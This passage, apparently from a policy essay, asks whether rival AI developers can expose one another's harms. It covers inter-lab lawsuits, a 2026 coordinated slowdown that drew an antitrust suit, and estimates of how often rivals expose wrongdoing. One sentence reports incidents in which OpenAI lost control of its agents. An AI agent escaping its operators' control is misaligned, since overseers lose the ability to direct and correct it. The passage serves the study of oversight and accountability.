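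The journalist Keach Hagey had already described Sutskever's complaints to the board, so the lawsuit mostly confirmed that account and added detail. Musk also had a personal quarrel with OpenAI that most competitors would not have. He chose which documents to emphasise, and OpenAI responded by publishing old emails to show that he had wanted a for-profit company. Each side's selection was misleading on its own, but readers could learn a good deal by comparing the two.

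Most suits between competitors are about competition, though. In August 2025 xAI and X sued Apple and OpenAI, alleging that the two had worked together to hold back rival chatbots. According to Fortune (2025), the complaint built on Musk's accusation that Apple unfairly favoured ChatGPT in its app store rankings. Such a case could reveal a lot about contracts but very little about whether ChatGPT is safe.

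### Agreements among a few companies

Companies that know each other well can also deal with problems privately. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about weaknesses and threats in their models. If one member tells another about a dangerous fault and the other fixes it, the model becomes safer but the public learns nothing. A count of public accusations would miss both this benefit and any agreement to hide the fault.

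By 2026 developers were also making joint statements about the pace of their work. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". The statement asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary, Fortune (2026) reports. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay urging developers to cooperate on slowing down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

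Six days later, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of agreeing to develop AI more slowly than competition would have required, which they say made subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation. Their lead lawyer argues that AI safety is too important to leave to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies. No court seems to have ruled on the claim yet.

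The companies are acting together mainly because one company can't achieve much alone. Anthropic had argued earlier in the year that a pause by a single developer would only change who was in front, and might let the least cautious company catch up. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also cites the fear that American companies would lose the lead to China. Amodei recognised the antitrust problem in his essay and asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety discussions. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it needed to wait for one.

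*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explained the legal danger of such an agreement in June. American courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they condemn some agreements to limit output without considering the justification. When engineers banned competitive bidding, the Supreme Court rejected their defence that competition would endanger public safety. A company that decides on its own to pause faces little risk because it has made no agreement. The September statements look more like independent decisions than a detailed pact, although the plaintiffs will argue that public replies can amount to an agreement.

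Coordination could make rivals watch each other more closely. One of Anthropic's conditions for a pause is that each developer can verify that the others have stopped. Felstead also describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a safety test, and the others are told and pause work on similar models. Both plans would give competitors information they now have no right to see. But the commitments and checks that would make a pause work are also the features most likely to make it illegal. Companies worried about antitrust suits may avoid useful safety cooperation altogether.

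The September agreement, if it was one, was made on social media and led to a lawsuit within a week. When four famous chief executives coordinate in public, someone will almost certainly object. A quiet understanding not to criticise one another would be much harder to detect, so the lack of any record of one is only weak evidence that none exists.

The leading developers still disagree openly. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its work over safety concerns, days after Anthropic argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that the major labs had reported that summer's security incidents themselves. The disagreement was about how to respond to risks they had already disclosed.

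### Whether rivals reach the break-even

The break-even value of 1% assumed that each investigation had a 5% chance of success. More generally, a field of 100 firms matches an industry of five when each rival is a fifth as likely to succeed as an investigation. With this ratio, we can use the fraud study without knowing how often investigations succeed.

In the five-firm industry, each firm faces 20 investigations and has four rivals. At the break-even, the four rivals together are worth 0.8 of an investigation, so they should make about 4% of exposures (0.8 of every 20.8). Clients and competitors exposed 4.6% of the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, or 1.8% when the frauds are weighted by penalties. If everyone else in their table counts as an investigator, the first share implies that r is about 1.2%, and the second that it is about 0.5%.

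Most large American companies probably have more than four comparable competitors, which makes the result worse for fragmentation. In an industry of ten firms, each firm would face ten investigations and nine rivals, and at the break-even point, rivals should account for about 15% of exposures. The shares in the fraud study would imply an r of only 0.3% or 0.1%. Removing the clients from the seven cases would lower r further.

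AI competitors may do better than this because they can test each other's products. Ten developers watching one another for two years have 180 chances to expose a rival, counting one chance per rival per year. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek, and Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers. If all four accusations are accurate, the exposure rate is about 2% per rival per year. But these accusations concerned harm to the accusers. Reporters revealed OpenAI's exit agreements and Meta's chatbot rules, authors who sued Anthropic exposed its library of pirated books, and California's attorney general obtained OpenAI's count of incidents in which it lost control of agents. No rival developer exposed any of these. If only harms to the public count, the four accusations are excluded and the estimate falls close to zero.

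r is therefore probably below 1%, but anything from about 0.1% to 3% is plausible. The fraud study's share for clients and competitors rests on only seven cases, so chance alone could put it anywhere between about 2% and 9%. Any estimate of r also applies only to today's companies, and r would probably be lower in a field of 100.

Rivals look less adequate as watchdogs if the number of frontier developers rises from five to 20, because each rival would have to contribute as much as a whole investigation. At that rate, rivals would make about 17% of exposures in the five-firm industry. The fraud study's figure is well below 17%, even if all seven cases came from competitors.
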